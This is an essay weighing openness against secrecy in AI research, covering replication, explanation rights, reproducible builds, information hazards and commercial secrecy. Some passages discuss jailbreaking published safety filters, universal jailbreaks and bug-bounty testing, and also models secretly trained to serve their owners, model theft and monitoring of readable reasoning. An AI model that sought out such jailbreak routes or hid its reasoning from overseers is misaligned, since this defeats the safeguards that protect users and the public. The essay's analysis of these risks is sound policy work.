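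Uljana Feest makes a different objection, drawn mainly from psychology. To repeat an experiment, researchers must know which of its features matter, but they often don't yet understand what they are measuring well enough to tell. A successful replication may then confirm that an effect exists without clarifying what it means. Feest thinks researchers would learn more by exploring what the effect depends on.

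AI benchmarks fit this description well. If a model scores 90% on a set of logic puzzles, rerunning the test will not show whether it reasoned through them or recalled the answers from its training data. A researcher would learn more by rewriting the puzzles, changing the names and numbers, and searching the training data for the originals. Feest's argument therefore gives researchers less reason to repeat a test exactly and more reason to seek access to the model and its data.

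### Trust in other people's results

In 1985, John Hardwig attacked the idea that a rational person should believe only what he or she can check. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or verified all the work. Each had to trust the others, and if that trust is irrational, then so is most of modern science.

Boyle's readers also relied on his word, since few of them had an air pump. Publishing everything about a large model would not end the need for trust. Most people who download an open-weight model never look at its training code, and those who read about a reproduction still have to trust whoever carried it out.

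Hardwig's argument shows that trust can be reasonable, but not that it always is. The physicists had colleagues who understood parts of the work, and rival laboratories that could test the result. A reader who trusts such a paper relies on the chance that somebody would have noticed a mistake. When a company keeps its model, data and test answers private, most of the people who might notice a mistake can't look for one. Hardwig later doubted that institutional checks could ever replace personal honesty. He may be right, but that is no reason to abandon them.

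In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended another kind of trust for computer simulations, whose calculations are often too long and complicated for any person to follow. They argue that scientists may still believe the results if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its specification and real data, from agreement between different models, from the record of similar methods, and from expert judgement.

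A doctor can reasonably rely on an AI system without understanding it. If the system has detected cancers in mammograms accurately at several hospitals, the doctor has a reason to trust it, and publishing its millions of weights would not make its reasoning easier to follow. The Google team took a similar position when it promised extensive testing before any clinical use.

But someone has to gather the evidence of reliability, and with a closed model the company holds most of it. The evidence also applies to a particular version. If the company replaces the model in March, a doctor can infer little about the new one from the accuracy that hospitals measured in February. Durán and Formanek's view therefore gives a strong reason to demand a stable version and tests by outsiders, but no reason to demand that a model's reasoning be understandable.

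### When the company asking for trust also profits

McKinney and colleagues declared that Google had funded their study and that they owned Google stock. These interests do not make their results wrong, and several of their critics also declared interests in medical AI companies. Scientists have always wanted fame, and Merton thought that scrutiny by rivals kept such motives from doing much harm. He expected more trouble where experts deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell a sound claim from a false one. AI companies announce results to customers and investors as well as to scientists.

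A motive to look good can weaken evidence even if everybody tells the truth. Suppose a company reports that its system reads scans better than doctors do, and a reader initially gives this a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that a better system passes a given test 90% of the time, and one that isn't better passes 5% of the time by luck. If the company ran one test and the system passed, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

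Now suppose the company ran ten independent tests and published one that the system passed. A system that isn't better would pass at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, while a better one would almost certainly do so. The published pass then raises the probability that the system is better to only 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%. The paper could look the same in both cases, so a reader who cannot see the company's records does not know which figure applies.

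The company can help by publishing its failures, as Boyle did, or by announcing its test before running it, but an outside test helps more. If outsiders ran one new test with the same error rates and the system passed, the probability would rise from 71% to about 98%. They would need a version of the system that doesn't change and cases that the company had not chosen, but they wouldn't need the company's code.

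## The moral, political and safety case for open inspection

Outside tests can show that an AI system is usually right, which is enough for many scientific purposes. Advocates of open inspection are also concerned about the power that governments and companies exercise through AI, users' freedom to study and change their software, and dangers that outsiders haven't thought to test for. These concerns call for different disclosures, so a company could satisfy one and ignore the others.

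### Power over other people

The Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare overpayments. It estimated fortnightly income by spreading each person's yearly earnings evenly across the year. If a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half, the system would assume the picker had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those without work, and could demand repayment of benefits the picker was entitled to. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken notices without learning exactly how the system had handled their own case.

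Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. They need explanations to stand up for their interests in ways such as commenting on proposed rules, adjusting their behaviour to existing ones and contesting mistakes. Washington, D.C., fired teachers partly on the basis of a complex proprietary scoring model, and the teachers could find nobody to tell them why, so they could not challenge their scores or work out how to improve them.

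Vredenburgh uses a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) to separate three levels at which an institution can explain its decisions. Functional transparency means knowing the general rule that connects a system's inputs to its outputs, such as the averaging of income. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, such as which earnings figure the computer used for the fruit picker. Vredenburgh thinks functional transparency is usually enough, and it is much less burdensome for an institution than a personal account of every decision. Vredenburgh would forbid a system that imposes serious harms or takes away entitlements when people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules.

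Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and not just to the people whom a decision affects. The idea has roots in the work of John Rawls, the 20th-century political philosopher. Rawls held that citizens should be able to know the principles behind their institutions, and that governments should justify their use of power with reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies could accept. Lazar asks for more than a justification. A decision could be perfectly justifiable although nobody outside the government knew how officials had reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. Lazar's argument runs roughly as follows:

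1. People who govern others in important matters must follow proper procedures and have authority from those they govern.
2. They meet this condition only if the governed can find out whether they meet it.
3. Governments and companies now govern people through AI systems.
4. The governed cannot find out whether this is happening properly without an explanation of how the system's decisions come about.
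5. Therefore those governments and companies must be able to explain the decisions to the people they govern.

Lazar supports the second premise with an imaginary town whose computer picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables, tells only them, and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper, the passer-by can't tell the constable from an impostor and has no reason to obey, so the secret appointment gives the constable no authority.

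The third premise probably covers less than Lazar supposes. Lazar uses "govern" to mean setting and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. A company whose software scores defendants for bail hearings in dozens of places plainly helps to govern, but one whose chatbot refuses to write a poem hardly does, since the user can go to a rival. Lazar replies that people can't opt out of the digital world without great personal sacrifice. That is true, but less so of any one chatbot.

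Another objection is that a reliable system needs no explanation, as Durán and Formanek held for computer simulations. Lazar accepts this for medicine, because researchers can run trials and patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. Bail is different because if a judge detains a defendant on a computer's prediction of a new offence, nobody will learn whether the defendant would have committed it.

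Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data the developer trained it on, who made the important choices, and whether someone of another race would have got a different result. He does not ask companies to explain a model's internal calculations. Citizens would learn little of what they need from published source code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a system is fair. It is insufficient because few people can read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. In machine learning, the code contains only the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. Publication also doesn't prove that officials used the published program honestly. In a visa lottery, for example, a corrupt official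 could rerun the draw until a friend's name came up, and the result would look the same as that of an honest draw.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because an authority can keep its rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everyone. Before it knows who the applicants are, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it. Later it proves mathematically that this rule produced each decision. A tax office could do this without showing tax cheats how to avoid an audit. But as Kroll and colleagues point out, a consistent rule can still be a bad one. Robodebt applied the same averaging to everybody, so it could have passed this test. Lazar's citizens would therefore still need somebody to examine the rule itself. When publishing the rule would defeat its purpose, Lazar would let elected representatives examine it in a secure setting.

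The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that openness makes anyone more trustworthy. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* summarises her argument, made in the BBC's Reith Lectures, that people who have to publish their reasons will hide the real ones and invent others for the public. A bank, for example, might announce a respectable lending rule and use a different one. A cryptographic proof would expose the discrepancy because it ties the announced rule to the actual decisions. O'Neill's objection would still apply to the bank's motives for choosing the rule, which the proof would not reveal.

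Explanations may also be useless to the people who receive them. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a relative with legal expertise, so Vredenburgh proposes providing free experts, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that opening up algorithms can leave citizens dependent on AI specialists to interpret them. Some dependence is unavoidable in a complex society, but it is much less troubling if the specialist works for the applicant, as a lawyer does, than for the company.

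### The freedom to change software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, which computers run. Someone who has only the object code can use a program but will find it very hard to change. In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman set out to guarantee users access to the source. His GNU General Public License, first released in 1989, lets anyone copy and modify a program, provided that whoever passes it on also supplies the source code under the same terms. Such licences are called copyleft because they use copyright to keep software open.

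Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that the licence worked because source code and program corresponded. A user with the source could rebuild the program, so a right to the source was a right to something useful. Language models break this correspondence. The weights play the part of object code, but they depend on everything that went into training, and not on code alone. A user who receives only some of those materials can't rebuild the model, or even check that the published recipe is the one the developer followed. The argument can be set out like this:

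1. Users are free to study and change software only if they can get the materials it came from and confirm that these are the right ones.
2. For an ordinary program, the source code and a compiler are enough.
3. For a model, users would need to be able to rebuild the weights from a complete set of inputs, because nobody can audit trillions of weights by reading them.
4. Therefore, to preserve users' freedom, developers must make their models rebuildable.

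Hatta's model is the reproducible build, a practice that free-software projects such as the operating system Debian have adopted. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If the result differs from the file that the project distributes, someone may have tampered with it. Hatta sets seven requirements for extending the practice to AI, with self-improving systems particularly in mind:

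| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Complete list of inputs | The exact training text, all code and settings, the starting weights or seed, the training program's internal state at each checkpoint, and the software and hardware |
| Deterministic training | The listed inputs give identical weights or, where that is impractical, weights within a stated tolerance |
| Specified software and hardware | The developer names the machines it used, or supplies software that removes the differences between machines |
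| Independent confirmation | Outside bodies retrain the model, or at least rerun it, and publish digital fingerprints of the results |
| Log of self-improvement | If a system modifies itself, a signed log with permanent entries records every change to its code, data and weights |
| Recursive verifiability | Every modified version is also reproducible and open to audit |
| Affordable cost | Obligations begin with small, specialised models, and outsiders may rebuild only samples of the training |

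Hatta describes the first five as engineering problems at different stages of maturity. The sixth is a research target that no existing design has been shown to meet. The last limits all the others, because few organisations could afford to rebuild a model with a trillion weights.

For small models, the first four requirements look achievable. Fully open releases already include most of the inputs, and engineers have made progress on repeating training exactly. The law is a greater obstacle to a complete list of inputs, because developers often have no right to republish the books, web pages and personal information in their training data. Allowing a tolerance makes the second requirement easier to meet but weakens the check on tampering, since a small change to the weights can alter how a model behaves. Cryptography can stop people from altering entries in the log, but it can't reveal that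 somebody failed to make one.

Reproducible builds also arrived too late to explain why copyleft worked. By Hatta's account, free-software developers have been working on them for over a decade, whereas the licence is 37 years old. For much of that time, users generally couldn't confirm that a program they compiled from source matched the distributed file bit for bit, but they could still fix and change the software. By the same reasoning, people who want to change a model need at most a recipe that gives an equivalent result, which is all the Open Source AI Definition requires. Often they don't need even that, since anyone with the weights can finetune them.

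An exact rebuild can confirm that the developer followed the published recipe, but not that the recipe is harmless. If someone had planted malicious documents in the training text, the rebuild would reproduce their effects.

Hatta's second reason for wanting a successor to copyleft is that copyleft has always depended on rewriting software being a lot of work, and AI has made it much easier. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintained a copyleft programming library called chardet, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the new version under a permissive licence. An analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for this to count as an independent rewrite. As of June, the dispute had not reached a court.

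This is good evidence that copyleft is weakening, but it does not give reproducible builds the legal force that copyleft had. Stallman's licence could impose conditions because it rested on copyright, whereas a company can ignore Hatta's requirements without breaking a licence. Hatta therefore suggests that governments demand at least the first four requirements in public procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine.

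In Creel's terms, Hatta wants structural transparency, together with run transparency for training. Someone who had both could rebuild a model exactly without knowing how it arrives at its answers. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argue that people too easily equate seeing inside a system with understanding and governing it. Openness also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what matters, and an organisation can hide something important by publishing it among masses of trivia.

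Even experts can miss flaws in public code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security program OpenSSL in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on the program, its code was public, and thousands of capable computer scientists worked with it, yet nobody identified the flaw until 2014, over two years later. Openness eventually helped, because outsiders could find the flaw and check the repair, but it didn't ensure that anyone would find it sooner. A published training run is far larger than OpenSSL and much harder to read, so publication will achieve little unless somebody pays people to study it.

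### Dangers that nobody has thought to ask about

In the first half of 2026, the evaluation group METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that every question needed an obvious connection to the risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in some form other than readable text, and all four companies said they did not use such designs. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have suggested better questions.

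The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the group could talk to other researchers, it heard many new considerations and perspectives on the problem.

Cotra's experience supports an argument for much wider access:

1. Researchers do not yet know which facts about an AI system and its training make it dangerous.
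2. Outsiders who must justify every question in advance will learn mainly about dangers they already suspect.
3. Company staff see more, but they are relatively few and their employer has an interest in what they conclude.
4. Therefore outsiders should be able to see nearly all AI research as it happens.

Research transparency is a central part of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and so delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the agreement, both countries adopt "total research transparency", so that each can see what the other is doing and they can discuss what to ban.

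The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would have companies do their frontier research in special datacentres that both governments monitor. One database would hold the weights, some of the training data and some hyperparameters, and no human could view it. Another would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Members of the public could request material from this second database, and everything that left the datacentre would enter a public record. The public could also buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. Plan A would thus have companies publish how they build their models but keep the weights secret, the reverse of what most open-weight developers do.

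To protect the weights, the plan limits all data leaving a datacentre to about one megabyte per second. At one byte per weight, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 32 days using the whole connection, while the public could see everything that went out.

The AI Futures Project expects total transparency to improve regulation. Officials would no longer depend on a company's own staff to interpret the evidence that its model was safe, because academics and rival companies could point out mistakes. Outsiders could also notice if a company trained a model to secretly serve its owners. Transparency would also give companies less reason to take risks. Many researchers value models that reason in readable text because people can monitor them, but each company has a motive to explore less readable alternatives in case a rival gets there first. If companies could see each other's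 experiments and copy the results, they would have less to fear from rivals and less to gain from going first.

The main drawback of open inspection is that secret projects could use the same research. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked in a secure site and auditors published redacted reports, it guesses about 47%, because researchers would still go home knowing much of the work. If nobody on the site could leave or communicate with the outside, it guesses about 14%. The project calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the figures are close, full publication would leak only about 20 percentage points more than a secure site that researchers can leave.

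Cotra acknowledges that total transparency would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property. The United States would also have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects the world to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop, but thinks that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

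A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that people might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. The reader also thought that companies would still gain from being first with a discovery. The first problem is more serious, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. The AI Futures Project's main defence against leaks is to limit how many new methods companies discover, which depends on the agreement with China. Without that agreement, companies would keep making discoveries at full speed and publish them all, so Plan A gives much less support to publishing everything now.

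People who argue for open inspection on safety grounds mostly want run transparency, in the form of a record of each training run and experiment. They can't demand functional transparency from the companies, because the companies' own researchers don't know the general rules by which a large model produces its answers. Outsiders want the records partly to help discover those rules.

Nguyen's objection to transparency is a particular problem for this argument. O'Neill worried that transparency would lead people to lie about their reasons, but Nguyen thinks it can do even more harm when people are honest. Experts often have reasons that they can't explain to people without their training. If they must justify their decisions in public, conscientious experts may act only on reasons that non-experts can follow, and the public then loses the benefit of their expertise. For example, an experienced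 researcher might want to stop an expensive training run because something about the results looks wrong, but let it continue under public scrutiny because they have no number to justify stopping it.

The AI Futures Project concedes a related danger it calls "safety theater". A company that couldn't keep its results private might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour, and outsiders would lose some of the evidence they most need.

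Nguyen objects to openness to the general public in matters that take expertise to judge. The objection applies much less to openness to other experts, who can follow a specialist's reasons and argue with them. Letting METR ask open-ended questions and discuss the answers freely with a few hundred independent researchers would remove most of the obstacles that Cotra describes, without requiring companies to show their research to everyone.

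## The security and commercial case for withholding

AI companies would object, for both security and commercial reasons, to showing their research even to a few hundred independent researchers. A company that discloses a valuable method loses money itself and may decide that openness is worth the loss, but if it discloses something dangerous, most of the victims will be people who had no say in the decision.

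### Knowledge that helps people do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some hazards lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others lie in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb, from which a capable engineer may be able to work out the rest. Even the news that somebody has succeeded can encourage others to try. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points out a danger in material that is already public and so spares an attacker from searching many options for the best one.

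AI research can create several kinds of information hazard. Model weights are the plainest data hazard, since they give a model's abilities to whoever runs them. A short description of a new training method may be enough for engineers elsewhere to reconstruct it. If a company announces that its model is unusually good at breaking into one kind of industrial control system, criminals learn where to look for weaknesses even if the company publishes nothing else.

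The details that help critics check a system often help attackers too. A full account of how Moonshot reduced its model's ability to write exploits would let critics judge whether the ability was gone or only hidden, but it would also show attackers what to restore. If a company published the filter that blocks dangerous requests, critics could measure how many harmless questions it stops, but attackers could try millions of wordings on a private copy, unnoticed, until one got through.

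Bostrom thought that the best response to information hazards is often to ignore them, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are. Suppression can also backfire. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, it became a bestseller. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote about secrecy and national security and argued that people with access to secrets owe much of their power to that access, so they naturally see publication as a danger. A company that appeals to information hazards should therefore at least be able to name the harm it fears and the people who could cause it.

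### Released weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep changing the protections around it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, for example, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps records of all traffic for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. It suspended access to the model after the launch and later restored it.

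Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or record-keeping. Further training can also undo any training the model received to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't repair or delete the copies. Meta had some experience of this in early 2023, when its language model LLaMA leaked online within weeks of its announcement.

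Defenders of withholding stress that a company can release the weights later if they turn out to be harmless, but it can't reverse a release. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both options open. This is a strong argument for a delay, but a weaker one for permanent secrecy. Waiting also prevents outside researchers from studying the weights, and it offers less protection once another developer has released a comparable model.

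Theft would have the same effect as publication, except that only the thief would benefit. Bostrom calls the strengthening of an adversary an enemy hazard. In his main example, from military research, a country invents a weapon, spies copy the blueprints, and the country later faces that weapon in war. He adds that leaks may become more frequent as the gap between leader and follower widens, so that the leader can never get more than about one generation ahead. Faster research would then only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. If AI works this way, a company worried about theft has a reason to develop dangerous abilities more slowly as well as to guard them better.

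### Ciphers, keys and models

Advocates of openness often answer the security case with a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily change, should have to stay secret. A secret design is a poor defence because many people have to know it, and one captured machine can reveal it.

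Modern cryptographers follow the rule. The design of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, is public. The US government chose it after a competition in which experts spent about three years attacking one another's proposals. An AES key can be 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, and knowing the design doesn't usefully shorten the search.

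Defenders of secrecy reply that a language model has no equivalent of a secret key. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gains its abilities, whereas reading the description of AES doesn't let anyone read other people's messages. No one yet knows how to build safeguards that withstand attackers who know everything about them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, so it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult to find that it can catch attackers first. A published design would help attackers find these jailbreaks faster.

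One could treat the weights like the key to a cipher, keeping them secret and publishing everything else. The AI Futures Project's Plan A does roughly this. The analogy is imperfect, because anyone with enough processors can use a complete training recipe to produce their own weights, whereas a description of a cipher does not help anyone copy the key. But training a frontier model costs far more than a lone criminal could pay, so a published recipe would mainly help companies and states, while published weights help everyone who can rent the machines to run them.

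Kerckhoffs's practical worry applies to AI companies too, because the people who know their designs change jobs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the data company Zeki analyzed where researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months went, and found that 25% joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI. A safeguard isn't very secure if it stops working when a former employee describes it. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason to have outsiders attack the safeguards, even if it isn't a good reason to publish the weights.

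### Two reasons in one sentence

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details for commercial reasons as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the training data and the training method. It explained these omissions in a single sentence, which cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

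The report gave more detail about performance. Shortly after training began, OpenAI forecast how well the finished model would predict text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It published a graph comparing the forecast with the result, but scaled the axis so that GPT-4's computation equalled 1. Readers could see how accurate the forecast was without learning how much computation OpenAI had used. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known benchmark, had got into the training data by mistake, and it left GPT-4's score on that benchmark out of the report.

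Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful, and said that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness in its early years.

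Sutskever made the same distinction at Stanford University that April. In Stanford eCorner's transcript of his remarks, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he imagined a model that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, from renting the space and hiring technicians to running the experiments. Releasing such a model would plainly be irresponsible, but he thought the models of the time were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason for closing them. He also gave the argument for openness, that it would keep a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology.

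By its chief scientist's own account, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 mainly for commercial reasons, and the safety reason was largely a prediction about future risks. Readers couldn't have learned this from the report, which gave the two reasons equal weight. When a company has both motives, its safety reason may be sincere, but outsiders can't verify that because the company would withhold the same details anyway. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to help judge the risks of a release.

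Competition can also push a company towards openness. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Soon afterwards OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he favoured publishing more of the company's research when asked whether it would do so. AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) quotes his description of the company's position on openness. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models but withheld the weights of its strongest ones.

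### One model in two versions

By 2026 models could do much of what Sutskever had predicted, and Anthropic began to give some users more access than others. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 had the classifiers and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the vetted organisations. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

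The same request can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Doctors use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the ability to make these predictions could also help someone design a harmful virus. A classifier that reads only the request can't reliably tell whether it came from a gene therapy researcher or a terrorist, so Anthropic checks who the user is.

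Anthropic reported that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The drawback was that a weaker model answered most questions about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than it would like, although they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions.

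Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from treating the model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to releasing a public version in less than three months. A sceptic could conclude that the original warning was exaggerated, or that the company was rushing to sell the model. Anthropic says it had built better safeguards, and the outside tests give that explanation some support. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same split for version 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that it was still in place in November, when organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

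Access to Mythos lets people do more with the model but not inspect it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods of both versions as undisclosed. A bank's security team can ask Mythos to attack the bank's own software, but the team knows no more than other customers about how Anthropic made the model.

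Fable's classifiers also detect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way for competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the copies might lack safeguards. This is a real security concern, but blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's sales, so the company would have reason to do it even if every copy were harmless.

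A precaution that hurts a company's business is better evidence of concern for safety than one that helps it. Sending biologists to a weaker model annoys paying customers, so Anthropic probably does it because it fears misuse. Keeping the architecture secret helps Anthropic compete, so the secrecy is weak evidence of concern for safety. The two precautions need separate justifications, even when a company announces them together.

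Some people inside the companies would withhold more. Mills (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Employees who own shares would gain from a successful launch, so their worry deserves more weight than a company's remark that its next product is frighteningly powerful. But a model that stays inside the company is the hardest for outsiders to examine, and keeping it there does not prevent an accident when the company itself uses it.

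### Why a company would keep a harmless method secret

The commercial case for withholding does not depend on models being dangerous. Developing a frontier model is expensive, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars. If a company spends a billion dollars on a model that costs 2 dollars per million tokens to run, and expects to sell 200 trillion tokens before the model is out of date, it must charge 7 dollars per million to break even. A rival that got the weights for free could charge 3 dollars and make a profit. A company that expected this would have little reason to spend the billion dollars.

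Trade-secret law gives some protection, but only to information that stays secret. In the United States, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information confidential, and it must be valuable because other people don't generally know it. A company can sue an employee who takes a secret training method to a competitor, but not a competitor who worked out the method independently or read about it in the company's own paper. Publication ends the protection permanently, so disclosing a trade secret is as irreversible as releasing model weights.

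Patents were meant to solve this problem by giving inventors who publish an invention a monopoly on it, usually for 20 years from the application. But they work poorly for AI. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to qualify. Much of a model's quality comes from thousands of small choices about data and settings rather than a single invention. A company would also struggle to prove that a rival had used its method in a private training run. A patent application often takes about two years, by which time most models are obsolete. Google patented the transformer, the design it published in 2017 that underlies most current language models, and competitors built their products on it anyway.

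The economist Kenneth Arrow identified another difficulty in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Suppose a small company finds a way to halve the cost of training and offers it to a larger one. The larger company will want to know how the method works before it pays, and once it knows, it can use the method for nothing. A confidentiality agreement helps, but large companies often refuse to sign one before they know what they are agreeing not to use. Companies can avoid this problem by selling a model's answers instead of the method. Customers can then try the model and decide what it is worth while the method stays secret.

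Arrow's paradox also weakens the case for secrecy when a company says, as Google's breast-cancer team did, that outsiders would have little interest in the details it withholds. Outsiders can't judge that claim without seeing the details, just as a buyer can't judge the price of a method without seeing it.

The commercial argument is strongest for recent methods. If open-weight models match closed ones after about three months, as Raschka estimated, then much of what a company knew two years ago no longer gives it an advantage. It could publish old training recipes with little commercial loss, and researchers would still learn from them. Commercial loss is also not a decisive reason to withhold. Drug companies spend heavily on research too, and they still have to show regulators their trial results.

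### Training data and copyright

Companies also have reason to hide what text they train on, because its owners may sue. In its first LLaMA paper, in February 2023, Meta listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site, among its training sources. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, citing the paper in their complaint. A judge rejected their main claim in 2025, partly because they had not shown that the model harmed the market for their books. By then Meta had spent two years defending a case that its disclosure had made easier to bring. In a separate case that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

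Vincent asked Sutskever whether the risk of such suits explained OpenAI's silence. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that the company withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. His reason for withholding the data is plausible, because the choice and mixture of text strongly affect a model's quality. But a company could describe its data in enough detail to satisfy a copyright owner without giving the exact mixture, for example by letting authors search for their own books.

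Fear of a lawsuit explains why a company stays silent, but it gives the public no reason to want that silence. If the company broke the law, secrecy protects it from people with a just claim. If it obeyed the law, disclosure may still lead to years in court, but that is a better argument for clearer copyright rules than for secret data. Users also have a practical reason to want the information. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car whose training had included no snow, and users of GPT-4 couldn't find out what its training had left out.

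### Tighter rules on publishing research

Google DeepMind was once known for publishing its discoveries. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had made publication harder (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer research now. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and that the new policy would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

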